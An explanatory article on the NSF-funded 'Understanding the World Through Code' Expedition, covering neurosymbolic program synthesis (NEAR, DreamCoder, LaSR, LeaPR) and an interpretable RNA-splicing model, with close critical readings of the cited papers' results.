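# "Understanding the World Through Code": the NSF Expedition on neurosymbolic programming

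## The grant, the team and the idea of learning programs

"Understanding the World Through Code" was a computer science research project that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded with $10 million over five years, starting in 2020. Its researchers wanted computers to learn scientific models from data and express them as readable programs, much like the simulation code that scientists write by hand. Most machine learning instead produces a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that people cannot read. Scientists can use the network's predictions but cannot follow how it makes them. The project's alternative was the neurosymbolic program, a model that combines readable code with neural networks and fits both to data.

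NSF announced the award in March 2020 as one of three new Expeditions in Computing, the largest single research investments made by its computer science directorate. The other two funded work on computational epidemiology and on an unconventional kind of computer for optimization problems. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT led the project, with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, the California Institute of Technology, Rice University, the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford University. The project had 12 principal investigators, including two at UT Austin, Swarat Chaudhuri and Isil Dillig, according to that university's *New Partnership Aims to Demystify Artificial Intelligence "Black Boxes"*. The MIT professors on the team included Regina Barzilay, Michael Carbin, Tommi Jaakkola, Martin Rinard and Phillip Sharp, according to MIT CSAIL's *Armando Solar-Lezama wins NSF Expeditions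 Grant*.

NSF divided the money into separate awards that share one abstract. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists MIT's part as award 1918839, with $2,181,832 under fiscal year 2019 and a budget period from 1 April 2020 to 31 March 2025. UT Austin expected about $1.65 million. The Grantome entry includes the plan and the budget but no report of outcomes.

In the abstract, the investigators write that almost every science now collects data in bulk. Learning algorithms are good at sifting it for interesting events, but much worse at devising a hypothesis that fits the data or an experiment that would test one. Code already gives scientists a format for hypotheses that is precise enough to test. Solar-Lezama told MIT CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's industry program, that once researchers can write a theory as code and get precise predictions out of it, they have "a theory that you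 can really take to the bank." The investigators therefore proposed algorithms that learn models in the form of code. Neural parts would pick up complex patterns in the data, and symbolic parts would represent the higher-level concepts.

They expected that scientists could build what they already know into the model, and then analyze the finished model to plan new experiments or infer causes. The second benefit is more ambitious, and readability alone doesn't guarantee it, because a short program can fit a dataset well and still be wrong about the mechanism behind it. Readability does make it more likely that somebody will notice the error.

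The investigators presented the project as research on scientific discovery, not AI risk. They look beyond science only in the last sentence of their argument, which mentions any setting that calls for interpretable models with "strong requirements on their desired behavior." That phrase is broad enough to include safety proofs for controllers.

### Program synthesis and its vocabulary

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification or fits examples. Many office workers have used it unknowingly through Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel. The user gives a few examples of how to rearrange some data, and the software constructs a small program that does the same to the rest. Solar-Lezama's best-known system, Sketch, is for programmers. They write the outline of a piece of code and leave holes where the details are difficult, and Sketch searches for code to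 fill the holes so that the whole satisfies certain correctness guarantees. Solar-Lezama says Sketch didn't make writing code much easier but turned out to be a useful engine inside other tools.

In the same interview, Solar-Lezama said that synthesis works best where a small program can do a lot. One way to keep programs small is to write them in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks are chosen for one subject. A DSL for animal behavior might include distances and accelerations, and one for phonology might include rules about vowels and consonants. In a neurosymbolic DSL, some of the building blocks are neural networks. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which pre-trained networks turn raw input, such as an image, into structured symbols, and ordinary constructs such as conditionals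 then work on those symbols. The paper also addresses the problem that many programs can fit the same examples, so the synthesizer may return one the user never intended.

Several members of the project helped write *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field. The survey suggests that the narrowness of a DSL can itself be useful, because a learner with fewer programs to choose from has less room to fit noise and may need less data. It also describes neurosymbolic models as "commonly" easier than neural networks to interpret and to verify formally. Interpretable here means that a person can read off how the model reaches its output. To verify a program formally is to prove mathematically that it meets a stated requirement on every input covered.

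*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020), which acknowledges one of the project's awards, defines a program as a pair (α, θ). The architecture α is the program's discrete structure, meaning which building blocks it uses and how they nest. The parameters θ are the numbers inside those blocks. A grammar generates the architectures by starting from a single blank and replacing blanks step by step, for instance with "if _ then _ else _", until none remain.

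The two halves need different learning methods. For a fixed architecture, gradient descent can find good parameters as it does in a neural network, by adjusting each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. But an "if" can't be changed gradually into a sum, so finding the architecture requires a search through separate candidates, and their number grows rapidly as programs get larger. Shah and colleagues built a search method called NEAR for this purpose.

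### Reading a learned program

One of the programs that NEAR found labels the behavior of mice. The data come from CRIM13, a set of tracked recordings of two mice in which behavior experts marked the action in each frame. Every frame supplies 19 numbers: four position coordinates, and 15 quantities derived from the positions, such as velocities and the distance between the animals. The program's task is to decide, frame by frame, whether a "sniff" is going on. In slightly plainer notation than the original, it is this:

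```
for each frame:
    if   0.0217 × distance − 0.2785 > 0
    then score = 3.7426 + weighted sum of four acceleration measurements
    else score = 1.822 − 0.2143 × distance
```

The first line applies the same rule to every frame. The second tests whether the distance between the mice exceeds 0.2785 / 0.0217, or about 12.8 in the dataset's units, so the "then" line applies to mice that are far apart and the "else" line to mice that are close. For close mice, the score is 1.822 when they touch and falls as the gap widens. For distant mice, it starts at 3.7426, and the accelerations raise or lower it with weights between −0.0025 and 0.0055. Shah and colleagues interpret the program to mean that the behavior is a sniff if the mice are close, and otherwise is a sniff if the difference between their accelerations is small.

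Anyone with a calculator can check that reading, which is much of the appeal of the format, but the check reveals some discrepancies. The score for close mice turns negative at a distance of about 8.5. If a positive score means "sniff", the program counts mice between 8.5 and 12.8 apart as close but still rejects the sniff. The code also matches the prose only loosely on accelerations, because a weighted sum cannot test whether a difference is small. If a large difference in one direction lowers the score, an equally large difference in the other direction raises it.

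The "if" is not quite an "if" either. Gradient descent needs a function without jumps, so Shah and colleagues replace the hard switch with a blend:

score = σ(β · test) · then + (1 − σ(β · test)) · else

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how steep it is. A large β makes the blend close to a real switch. But with β = 1, the line meant for distant mice would still have a weight of 43 percent when two mice are in contact, since σ(−0.2785) ≈ 0.43. So although every operation is visible, working out what the program does in a given frame takes more care than the one-sentence version suggests.

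The program's accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, a standard black-box model for sequences. That is a small loss for a four-line model, although accuracy is a lenient measure when the behavior of interest is rare. The evidence that the program is interpretable is the researchers' own reading of it. They did not ask biologists to use it, and they list evaluating interpretability in real applications as future work.

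### Chemistry, language and computer systems

The investigators chose to try the idea in four areas: organic chemistry, RNA splicing (the step at which a cell cuts segments out of the RNA copy of a gene), cognitive and behavioral science, and computing systems. The mouse program is part of the behavioral work. Published work from MIT shows what learned symbolic models can do in chemistry, the study of language and computing systems, though its ties to the grant vary.

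The tie to the Expedition is weakest in chemistry. In *Data-Efficient Graph Grammar Learning for Molecular Generation*, Guo, Thost and colleagues (2022) acknowledge support from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the chemical company Evonik, but not from NSF. Their paper still illustrates the Expedition's aims well. They wanted to generate new molecules of a given class from only a dozen or so examples, far too few for the usual neural generators. Their model is a grammar whose rules rewrite graphs. Each rule replaces a placeholder with a fragment of a molecule, and a molecule is complete when no placeholders remain.

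The algorithm learns the rules by running this process backwards. It starts from the known molecules, repeatedly collapses a group of bonds or rings into a placeholder, and records each collapse as a rule. A neural network chooses what to collapse. The algorithm then samples molecules from the resulting grammar, scores them for qualities such as diversity and ease of synthesis, and adjusts the network to favor choices that led to better scores.

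Guo and colleagues trained the system on 11 isocyanates, a class of building blocks for polymers. Of the molecules it generated, 96.3 percent were isocyanates, compared with 79.8 percent for the best rival method. A separate planning program found a way to make only 27.2 percent of them from commercially available ingredients, though no rival got above 6 percent. A chemist can identify the group of atoms that defines the class by looking in the grammar for the rule that all the training molecules share.

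The work on language is more closely connected to the team because Solar-Lezama is a co-author, though this doesn't show that the grant paid for it. *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automates a standard exercise for linguistics students. English speakers write the plural of "dog", "cat" and "horse" with an *s*, but pronounce the ending as /z/, /s/ and /əz/. A linguist explains this with one underlying suffix, /z/, and rules that change it after certain sounds. Given a table of words and their meanings, the system must work out the stems, prefixes and suffixes (the lexicon) and an ordered list of sound rules that together reproduce every word exactly. It looks for the most probable theory that does so, using a score that favors a compact lexicon and few, simple rules.

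The search runs on Sketch. Looking for a whole set of rules at once takes too long, so the algorithm begins with an empty theory, then repeatedly finds words the theory gets wrong and searches for the smallest change that accounts for them. Solving a problem takes 3.6 hours on average.

Ellis and colleagues tested the system on 70 textbook problems from 58 languages. It recovered the entire lexicon in 60 percent of the problems and most of it in 79 percent. They also graded the system's rules for 15 randomly chosen problems, in consultation with Albright, a linguist. Where the lexicon was fully correct, the system had nearly always found all the correct rules and rarely added spurious ones. This is stronger evidence of interpretability than the mouse program provided, because the rules could be compared with an accepted expert analysis. In one Polish problem, the system's alternative theories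 exposed a flaw in the textbook. All the stems in the exercise happened to have the vowel /o/ or /u/, a pattern its author had not intended.

The result has two caveats. Textbook problems are tidy, with at most a few hundred words and a handful of phenomena each, and the DSL already had a good deal of linguistics built into it. When Ellis and colleagues removed two of its central notations, the system could solve only the simplest problems. The model also contains no neural network, so it is an example of program synthesis but not of neurosymbolic programming. Its creators recommend hybrid models to handle the less regular parts of language.

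In computing systems, *DiffTune* (Carbin and co-authors, 2020) learned only a program's parameters, without changing its code. The program was llvm-mca, a simulator that engineers use to predict how fast a processor will run a short stretch of code. It depends on a large set of numbers describing the processor, which experts had supplied. Gradient descent can't tune those numbers directly, because the simulator is ordinary code and has no usable gradient. *DiffTune* therefore trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, used the network's gradients to find better numbers, and put those numbers back into the original simulator. With them, llvm-mca had a lower average error on Intel processors than with the experts' values.

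The engineers discard the neural network at the end and keep a simulator whose code they already know. It is less clear how far they can trust the individual values. The training data are coarse, end-to-end timings, so a value can make the predicted total more accurate without matching the hardware property it is supposed to describe.

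## Searching for programs: mouse behaviour and the use of language models

The "sniff" program is one of a vast number that the same grammar could have produced. Trying them all is impractical because each needs its own training run to determine how well it fits. Shah and colleagues designed NEAR (Neural Admissible Relaxation) to evaluate unfinished programs. It substitutes neural networks for the unwritten parts, and none of these networks remain in the finished program.

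### How NEAR searches

NEAR looks for the architecture α and parameters θ that minimize

s(α) + ζ(α, θ)

The first term, the structural cost s(α), is the sum of the costs of the grammar rules used to build the program. The second term is the prediction error, defined in the theory as the share of wrong labels. In the experiments, Shah and colleagues used an error based on the F1 score instead. Extra code is worth having only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the structural cost.

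The search starts from a single blank and applies one rule at a time. Each step adds a penalty for its rule, and the last step also adds the error of the finished program. The best program is the one whose path from the blank has the lowest total. This path is hard to find because the error, often the larger part of the total, appears only at the end.

To estimate it earlier, NEAR puts a small neural network in each blank and trains the networks together with the parameters the program already has. The error that remains is the estimate, h. The reasoning is that a large enough network can imitate any code that might fill the blank. If even the network can't get the error below 0.3, no code should be able to. NEAR then hands the estimate to A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths. A* adds h to the cost paid so far, g:

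f = g + h

It always extends the program with the lowest f, and stops when that program is a finished one.

Here is an invented example in which every rule costs 0.05. After one step there are two unfinished programs:

| Unfinished program | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| if _ then _ else _ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| average of _ over the last ten frames | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A* extends the "if" program. For brevity, suppose there is only one way to fill its three blanks, and count that as a single step. The finished program uses four rules and has an error of 0.24, so its total is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44. That is more than the averaging program's 0.35, so A* goes back to that one. Its finished version uses two rules and has an error of 0.31, for a total of 0.41. Nothing else on the list is lower, so A* returns this program.

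A* is certain to find the lowest-cost program if h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Such a heuristic is called admissible. In the example, the averaging program had a remaining cost of 0.36 (0.05 for a rule and 0.31 in error), and h was below that, at 0.30. NEAR's estimate tends to be low because it ignores the cost of the rules still to be added and because networks are more flexible than code. But a real network has a limited size and its training can stall, so Shah and colleagues assume only that h exceeds the remaining cost by no more than some constant ε.

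That is enough for a weaker guarantee, that the program A* returns costs at most ε more than the best one. Let C be the cost of the returned program and C* the cost of the best. When A* returned its program, some unfinished version of the best program was still on the list. A* picks the lowest f, so that version's f was at least C. Its f was also at most C* + ε, because g plus the true remaining cost is C* and h overshoots by at most ε. So C ≤ C* + ε. In the example, if training had stalled at an error of 0.40 for the averaging program, its f would have been 0.45 and A* would have returned the "if" program. The estimate would have been 0.04 too high, and the returned program would have cost 0.03 more than the best.

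The value of this guarantee depends on ε, and the theorem that networks can approximate any function gives no figure for ε. Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024), in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, object that the assumptions behind NEAR's estimate typically fail in practice, because the networks would have to be very large and training would have to find the global optimum. The settings for the mouse experiments are consistent with this objection, since the networks had between 6 and 15 units and made six passes through the data. Shah and colleagues also kept only eight unfinished programs on the list at a time, which, as they acknowledge, gives up the guarantee in exchange for speed. Simply using bigger networks would not solve the problem, because if a network gets the error close to zero for every unfinished program, A* has no basis for choosing between them.

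Mell and colleagues get a true bound by reasoning about whole ranges of parameters at once. Consider the rule "sniff if the distance is at most c" and two frames. In one, the mice are 101 units apart and there is no sniff. In the other, they are 65 apart and there is a sniff. For any c between 0 and 50, the rule labels both frames "no sniff", so its accuracy is one half. For any c between 75 and 100, it labels both correctly, so the search can discard every value below 50 without trying any. On NEAR's mouse tasks, this method was far faster than one based on a general-purpose logic solver, which was competitive only with three or four recordings. The guarantee from Mell and colleagues' method applies to the examples supplied, not to new data.

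### Results on mice, flies and basketball players

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR with A* and with IDS-BB, a depth-first search that drops an unfinished program once its f exceeds the cost of the best finished one. They used two tasks from the mouse data: "sniff", and "other", which means that nothing of interest is happening. The Fly-vs.-Fly data required the program to sort the movements of fruit flies into seven actions, and the basketball data required it to work out who had the ball. The comparison methods were four other ways of searching for programs and a recurrent neural network. These are the mean F1 scores over three runs:

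| Method | Mice, sniff | Mice, other | Flies | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain enumeration | .221 | .762 | .863 | .857 |
| Best rival program search | .338 | .768 | .868 | .857 |
| NEAR with IDS-BB | .446 | .768 | .892 | .903 |
| NEAR with A* | .369 | .764 | .885 | .918 |
| Recurrent network | .481 | .785 | .964 | .950 |

NEAR beat the other program searches on three of the four tasks, although they had at least as much time. On the fourth, "other", a genetic algorithm did just as well. NEAR's advantage seems to come from reaching larger programs. On "sniff", enumeration reached programs with an average depth of 3, and NEAR reached programs with an average depth of 6.

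Shah and colleagues write that NEAR's programs lose at most 10 percent in F1 against the recurrent network. This is true of IDS-BB, whose largest loss is about 7 points, on the flies, but not of A*. On "sniff", A* scores .369 against the network's .481, a loss of 11 points, or 23 percent of the network's score. The "sniff" results are also very noisy. The standard deviation across the three A* runs was .114, larger than the gap between the two versions of NEAR, so we can't tell from the table which version is better on this task. Shah and colleagues stress the need for repeated runs here.

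Ranking the searches by accuracy instead of F1 would have given a very different order. Plain enumeration has the highest accuracy of any program search on "sniff", .851, but one of the lowest F1 scores. In an invented example, 15 frames in 100 contain a sniff, and a program finds two of them and raises one false alarm. It classifies 86 frames correctly, the two sniffs and 84 of the others, so its accuracy is .86. But it misses 13 of the 15 sniffs, and its F1 score is .22. A program that never reported a sniff would still have an accuracy of .85. The four-line "sniff" program's accuracy of 0.87 is therefore a poor measure of how well it finds sniffs.

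### Do short programs make readable models?

In NEAR, Shah and colleagues call a program's structural cost, which measures its size, a proxy for interpretability. They weight this cost by λ so that users can choose how much accuracy to give up for a simpler program, and they illustrate the trade-off with two more programs for "sniff".

With λ = 8, the search returned a program of depth 2 that averages a weighted sum of the mice's positions over the last ten frames. The researchers interpret it as reporting a sniff when the intruder mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. This program is easy to follow, but its F1 score is 0.22. With λ = 1, the search returned a program of depth 8 that scores 0.46, close to the network's 0.48. Shah and colleagues say this program is harder to interpret. They describe it as starting with a bias for position, then using the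 speed of the mice if they are close together and moving slowly, and the distance between them otherwise.

The small program is still useful because a critical reader can quickly see that it has learned where in the cage sniffing tended to happen, not what sniffing looks like. The larger program also includes a position term, so it may rely on the same shortcut, but the shortcut is harder to notice there.

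Structural cost also leaves out much of what makes code hard to read. It counts rules, but one rule can add a whole set of weights. The soft "if" also made the programs harder to read, since its steepness β was only 1 in all of these experiments. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders*, used NEAR to find groups of similar behavior without labels, and concluded that interpretability "ultimately depends on the DSL". They thought a program that sorted behavior into ten classes by matrix multiplication might not be very interpretable, so they learned several programs that each make a yes-or-no decision.

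In a follow-up study, *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior*, Tjandrasuwita, Sun and colleagues (2021) fitted separate programs to the labels that nine experts had given the same mouse videos. Differences between the programs were meant to show which movements, and which moments before and after a frame, each expert relied on. They report that domain experts found the programs "qualitatively" interpretable, but they describe no test in which readers had to predict a program's output or find a fault in it.

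The question was still open in 2022. *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science*, a review of the field by Sun, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues that the Expedition supported, lists several qualities a good explanation might have, including compactness, completeness and stability. Of these, structural cost addresses only compactness. The review calls measuring these qualities across the sciences an open problem and recommends evaluations with users.

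The same paper describes NEAR's "sniff" program as reporting a sniff between distant mice if their accelerations are small. Shah and colleagues had written that the difference between the accelerations must be small, which is a different condition. The two papers share three authors, so even when code is only four lines long, its shortness does not guarantee a correct reading by the people who built the method.

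### Learning the language as well as the program

In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, Chaudhuri names two broad obstacles. One is the size of the search, which NEAR reduces but doesn't remove. The other is that an expert has to write the DSL, and a language that is too narrow can exclude the right answer.

DreamCoder addresses both by extending its own language. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, a paper with Solar-Lezama among its authors, give the system a few basic operations and a collection of problems, and let it repeat a cycle of three phases:

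- It searches for programs that solve the problems, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try.
- It looks for fragments that its solutions have in common, rewriting the programs where necessary to expose them, and adds a fragment to its library if that makes the library and the solutions shorter overall.
- It trains the neural network on its past solutions and on random programs generated from the library.

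The difficulty of the search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. A library makes programs shorter but adds choices, and the network narrows those choices. One of the system's 109 list problems was to sort numbers. It had already built a function that finds the nth largest number in a list, so it could sort by finding the largest, the second largest and so on. That solution takes five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

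The shorter version is also easier to read if the reader knows what the library functions do. It is harder to tell whether the method carries over to scientific data. Sun and colleagues point out that library learning had worked on problems with a few clean examples each, and never more than hundreds of data points. Behavior recordings have thousands of noisy frames, and labels for hundreds of behaviors would be very expensive.

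### Language models as program writers

Chaudhuri calls large language models "a powerful response to both challenges". Because they are trained on enormous amounts of code, they can propose a plausible program without working through a grammar, and their training also gives them some knowledge of most scientific subjects before the search begins. He adds, however, that generating entirely new kinds of program was still a hard open problem when he wrote.

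His own group tried the combination in LaSR, a system for symbolic regression, which is the search for a formula that fits a dataset. Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), who acknowledge the same Expedition award as NEAR's developers, describe it in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*. LaSR builds on PySR, an existing program that evolves a population of formulas by random changes and recombination. In LaSR, a language model makes a small share of those changes, only 1 percent in the main experiment. After each round, the model uses the best and worst formulas to write notes in plain English on what seems to help. These notes, called concepts, go into a library that guides the model's later suggestions.

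The benchmark was a set of 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures on Physics, with a little noise added to the data. LaSR recovered 72 exactly, and PySR recovered 59. However, the 72 is the combined total from a series of runs in which each new setup tried only the equations that the earlier ones had missed. The first and weakest setup, which used a small open model, solved 67, and the paper's introduction gives LaSR's score as 66. Repeated runs of the same kind did not raise PySR's score. LaSR's advantage therefore looks real, but for a single run it may be closer to seven or eight equations than thirteen.

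A language model has probably seen Feynman's equations before, so Grayeli and colleagues made up 41 unusual equations that no textbook contains. On new data from these equations, LaSR's formulas explained 91 percent of the variation and PySR's explained 7 percent. This is good evidence that LaSR does not rely on recall alone, although the test measured only how closely the formulas fit the data, not whether they matched the original equations. In another test, LaSR did much worse on the Feynman equations when the researchers removed the variable names. A symbol such as θ suggests an angle, and an angle suggests a sine or cosine. An expert would otherwise have to build this kind of prior knowledge into a DSL.

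The concepts are less impressive. One is that good expressions "exhibit a balance between mathematical operations", which would not help a physicist. Grayeli and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee that a concept is correct, and that a concept that improves the search may still mislead a scientist who takes it seriously.

LaSR still relies mostly on evolution, but later systems give the language model a larger part. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), which came from outside the Expedition, describes a system in which the model writes the measurements used to make a prediction, each as a short Python function. Decision trees then combine these measurements. In one version, the algorithm finds the branch of a tree that makes the most errors, shows the model which examples end up there, and asks for a new function that would tell them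 apart. For a branch that confused handwritten fives with eights, the model wrote a 30-line function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since an eight has fewer than a five.

The resulting models, called LeaPR, contain no neural network and do well when data are limited. In chess, the LeaPR model that was best at choosing moves matched a leading engine's choice 33.5 percent of the time after training on 200,000 positions. A neural network trained on 50 million positions matched it 30.3 percent of the time, though the same kind of network reached 58.5 percent with 500 million. MICDE's *Learning Interpretable Models of Scientific Data*, a project page from the University of Michigan, announces plans to extend the method to climate science, materials science and neuroscience.

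Such a model is easier to interpret in parts than as a whole. A single function is clear, and often has a comment explaining its purpose, but a chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of these functions, with 500 decision trees on top. To find out why a LeaPR model had misclassified a land bird as a water bird, Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP, a technique that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction and that researchers also apply to black boxes. They traced the error to functions that detect vegetation in the background. The functions' plain descriptions made the fault easy to understand, but only after SHAP had located it.

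In psychology, researchers have begun using language models to write programs that predict the choices of people or animals. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes such models as "inherently interpretable" because they are code. NEAR's depth-8 program and LeaPR's thousands of functions are reasons to doubt that. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, raise the related objection that earlier systems of this kind often favor accurate predictions over a plausible account of the mind. Their system, DisCo, also uses a language model to evolve programs, but a validator rejects those with an invalid structure and a cleaner removes redundant parameters. On three behavioral tasks, its models predicted about as well as specialized ones. Without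 the structural checking, they tended to violate known constraints on behavior.

All this weakens the case for a specialized search like NEAR's, at least where a good program resembles code that people have already written. In those cases a language model can propose a sensible architecture directly, and current models are far more capable than the ones used in LaSR's tests, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3. But neither the LaSR nor the LeaPR experiments used the mouse data, so they don't show how a language model would compare with NEAR on it. Besides shortening the search, a DSL keeps programs small and rules out forms that make no scientific sense. A model that can write any Python has neither restriction. DisCo's validator and cleaner restore some of this control by checking programs after they are written.

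## An interpretable model of RNA splicing

NEAR's programs are short, which makes them readable but somewhat less accurate. For RNA splicing, another of the project's application areas, the researchers instead kept a neural network but forced one of its middle layers to represent where particular proteins attach to the RNA, something biologists can measure.

To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, cuts out stretches called introns and joins the remaining pieces, called exons, into the final message. Mammalian genes have ten or more introns on average. The cell cuts at splice sites, a 5′ site where an intron begins and a 3′ site where it ends. Both kinds of site have typical short sequences, called motifs, but these don't fully explain which sites the cell uses. Much also depends on RNA-binding proteins, which attach near a possible site and make the cell more or less likely to cut there.

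SpliceAI, a deep neural network, predicts splice sites very accurately from up to 10,000 bases (letters of RNA) of surrounding sequence. It is widely used, and Chao, Mao and colleagues have rebuilt it so that others can train it on more species (*OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI enabling easy retraining*). But SpliceAI is a black box. Researchers can alter one base at a time and see how the prediction changes, which gives clues about a single site but not about which features matter in general.

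*Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative called the Sparse Adjusted Motif (SAM) model. Solar-Lezama and Phillip Sharp are among the co-authors, and the paper acknowledges MIT's part of the Expedition grant.

### From sequence to splice sites

SAM has three parts. The first, the splice-site identifier, is a small neural network that scores each position from its immediate surroundings, 9 bases for a 5′ site and 23 for a 3′ site. It is deliberately lenient enough to keep about 99 percent of the real sites, but it still rules out all but 1 to 2 percent of positions. The rest of the model can choose only among the positions it keeps.

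The motif layer estimates where each of 79 human RNA-binding proteins attaches. It uses laboratory measurements of which short RNA sequences each protein binds most strongly outside the cell. Earlier researchers had turned these measurements into scoring tables, typically about 11 bases long, which Gupta and colleagues call fixed motifs. For each protein, the layer keeps only the highest-scoring positions, about 0.18 percent of the total, and sets the score everywhere else to zero.

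The Aggregator combines the two. It first weights each binding site based on what lies within about 200 bases on either side. A second network then runs along the whole sequence and gives each candidate splice site its final score.

A protein may bind differently in a living cell than in a test tube, for instance because other proteins are attached to it. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the motifs change while the model learned to predict splice sites. An unconstrained motif could become unrelated to its protein, so they confined each adjusted motif to sites that the fixed motif already scores highly.

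Suppose the layer may keep two sites for some protein. The fixed motif selects twice as many, with scores of 9, 7, 5 and 4. A small neural network then uses 21 bases around each site to change the scores to 9, 3, 6 and 8. The layer keeps the first and last sites. It can't keep a site outside the original four, even if that site would help predict splicing. At full scale, an adjusted motif's top 1,000 sites must all come from the fixed motif's top 2,000. The adjusted motifs still fit the original laboratory data, where they were on average 0.11 percent more accurate than the fixed ones.

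### Why the middle layer must be sparse

The 79 scores at every position could easily contain enough information to reconstruct the RNA sequence. The Aggregator is a powerful network, so it could then learn its own black-box rules from the sequence, regardless of what the scores are supposed to mean. The model would be accurate, but its protein labels would not explain its predictions.

Keeping only 0.18 percent of the scores is meant to prevent this. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) introduced the method. The layer subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The algorithm sets the threshold from the data so that the desired share of scores stays above zero. A network that starts with a very small share gets stuck, because too little information comes through to learn from. For splicing, the researchers therefore started by keeping 75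 percent of the scores and cut that share by a quarter whenever the model reached a target accuracy. Reaching 0.18 percent takes 21 cuts.

Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much information the layer can pass on:

H/L ≤ M[H(B(δ)) + δη]

H/L is the information per base, in bits. M is the number of proteins, δ is the share of positions where a protein may have a site, and η is the number of bits in each nonzero score. H(B(δ)) is the information in a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability δ:

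H(B(δ)) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.0018 this is about 0.0190 bits. A typical score contains about 2 bits, so δη is 0.0036, and the bound is

79 × (0.0190 + 0.0036) ≈ 1.79 bits per base

Each of four equally likely letters carries 2 bits, and Gupta and colleagues require the layer to stay below 1.91 bits. The result narrowly meets that limit. Doubling δ would raise the bound to about 3.3 bits, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

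The bound rules out a perfect copy of the sequence in the motif layer, but the layer could still contain a partial one. To measure how much the layer retains, the researchers trained a network to rebuild the sequence from it. The network got 59 percent of the bases right, which corresponds to 1.16 bits per base. Random guessing would get about 25 percent, so the layer reveals a good deal about the sequence, though far from all of it. This was a single experiment, and a better network might recover more.

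The calculation also leaves out the splice-site identifier, whose scores go to the Aggregator too. By the same formula, the locations of its candidate sites alone could add about 0.25 bits, bringing the total to roughly 2.03, which is above the limit. Gupta and colleagues reply that the identifier contributes very little because it flags so few positions and they train it separately. The second reason is stronger, since separate training prevents the identifier from learning a code for the Aggregator. But it depends on how the model learns, and the mathematical guarantee covers only the motif layer.

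### Do the motifs still stand for proteins?

The researchers tested the models on 730 genes that SpliceAI's developers had set aside for testing. Accuracy here is the share of real splice sites a model finds when it may name exactly as many sites as there are. Some of the results come from a quicker training method that costs one or two percentage points:

| Model | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
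| Fixed motifs | standard | 67.2% |
| Fixed motifs | quick | 65.3% |
| Neural motifs trained only on laboratory data | quick | 64.1% |
| Adjusted motifs | quick | 78.6% |

SpliceAI was more accurate than any of these on the same genes. The splice-site identifier alone found only about a quarter of the sites. The neural motifs trained on laboratory data serve as a control. They have the same flexible design and 21-base window as the adjusted motifs but did no better than the fixed ones, so the adjusted motifs' improvement must come from what they learned from splicing.

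The adjusted motifs may identify binding sites more accurately, or they may encode other information in which half of their candidates they keep, which the Aggregator trained alongside them could learn to use. To test this, Gupta and colleagues replaced every nonzero motif score with 1, retrained the fixed-motif Aggregator on these simpler inputs, and then gave it the adjusted motifs, which it had never seen. If the adjusted motifs depended on such a code, accuracy should have fallen or at best stayed the same, but it rose from about 68 percent to about 71 percent.

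So at least part of the improvement comes from better information of the kind the fixed motifs provide, but the test doesn't account for all of it. With their own Aggregator, the adjusted motifs scored 78.6 percent even with quick training, and replacing the scores with ones lowered the result by only 1.2 to 2.9 percent. That leaves a gain of roughly eight points over the fixed motifs, of which about three remained after the swap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the adjusted motifs' own Aggregator makes better use of the strength of each site. But the swap had already removed the strengths, so the other five points or so remain unexplained.

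An assay called eCLIP provides a more direct, independent test. It records approximately where a protein binds RNA in living cells, and SAM had used none of its data. For the 18 proteins with suitable data, the adjusted motifs matched the eCLIP sites better than the fixed motifs did. To estimate the largest possible improvement, the researchers trained motifs of the same design directly on eCLIP data. The adjusted motifs achieved about 50 percent of that improvement in exons, but only about 10 percent in introns.

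The ceiling is rough, because motifs trained on eCLIP may also pick up quirks of the assay. These motifs predicted splicing less accurately than fixed motifs for the same 18 proteins (50.3 percent versus 56.8 percent). Still, the result in exons is good evidence for the model, because it was not rewarded in training for matching these measurements.

The researchers also checked whether proteins affect splicing in the model as they do in cells. Proteins of the SR family usually promote the use of an exon when they bind inside it, and hnRNP proteins usually suppress it. In the model, 16 of 23 proteins acted as expected for their class: 7 of the 8 SR and related proteins and 9 of the 15 hnRNPs. The SR exception, SRSF10, is known to be atypical, so the model may be right about that one too. The hnRNP result is less convincing, since three proteins acted in the wrong direction and three had mixed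 effects. If each of the 23 had an even chance of acting as expected, 16 or more would do so about one time in 20. Fixed motifs gave similar results, so this test supports the model's overall design but not its adjustments to the motifs.

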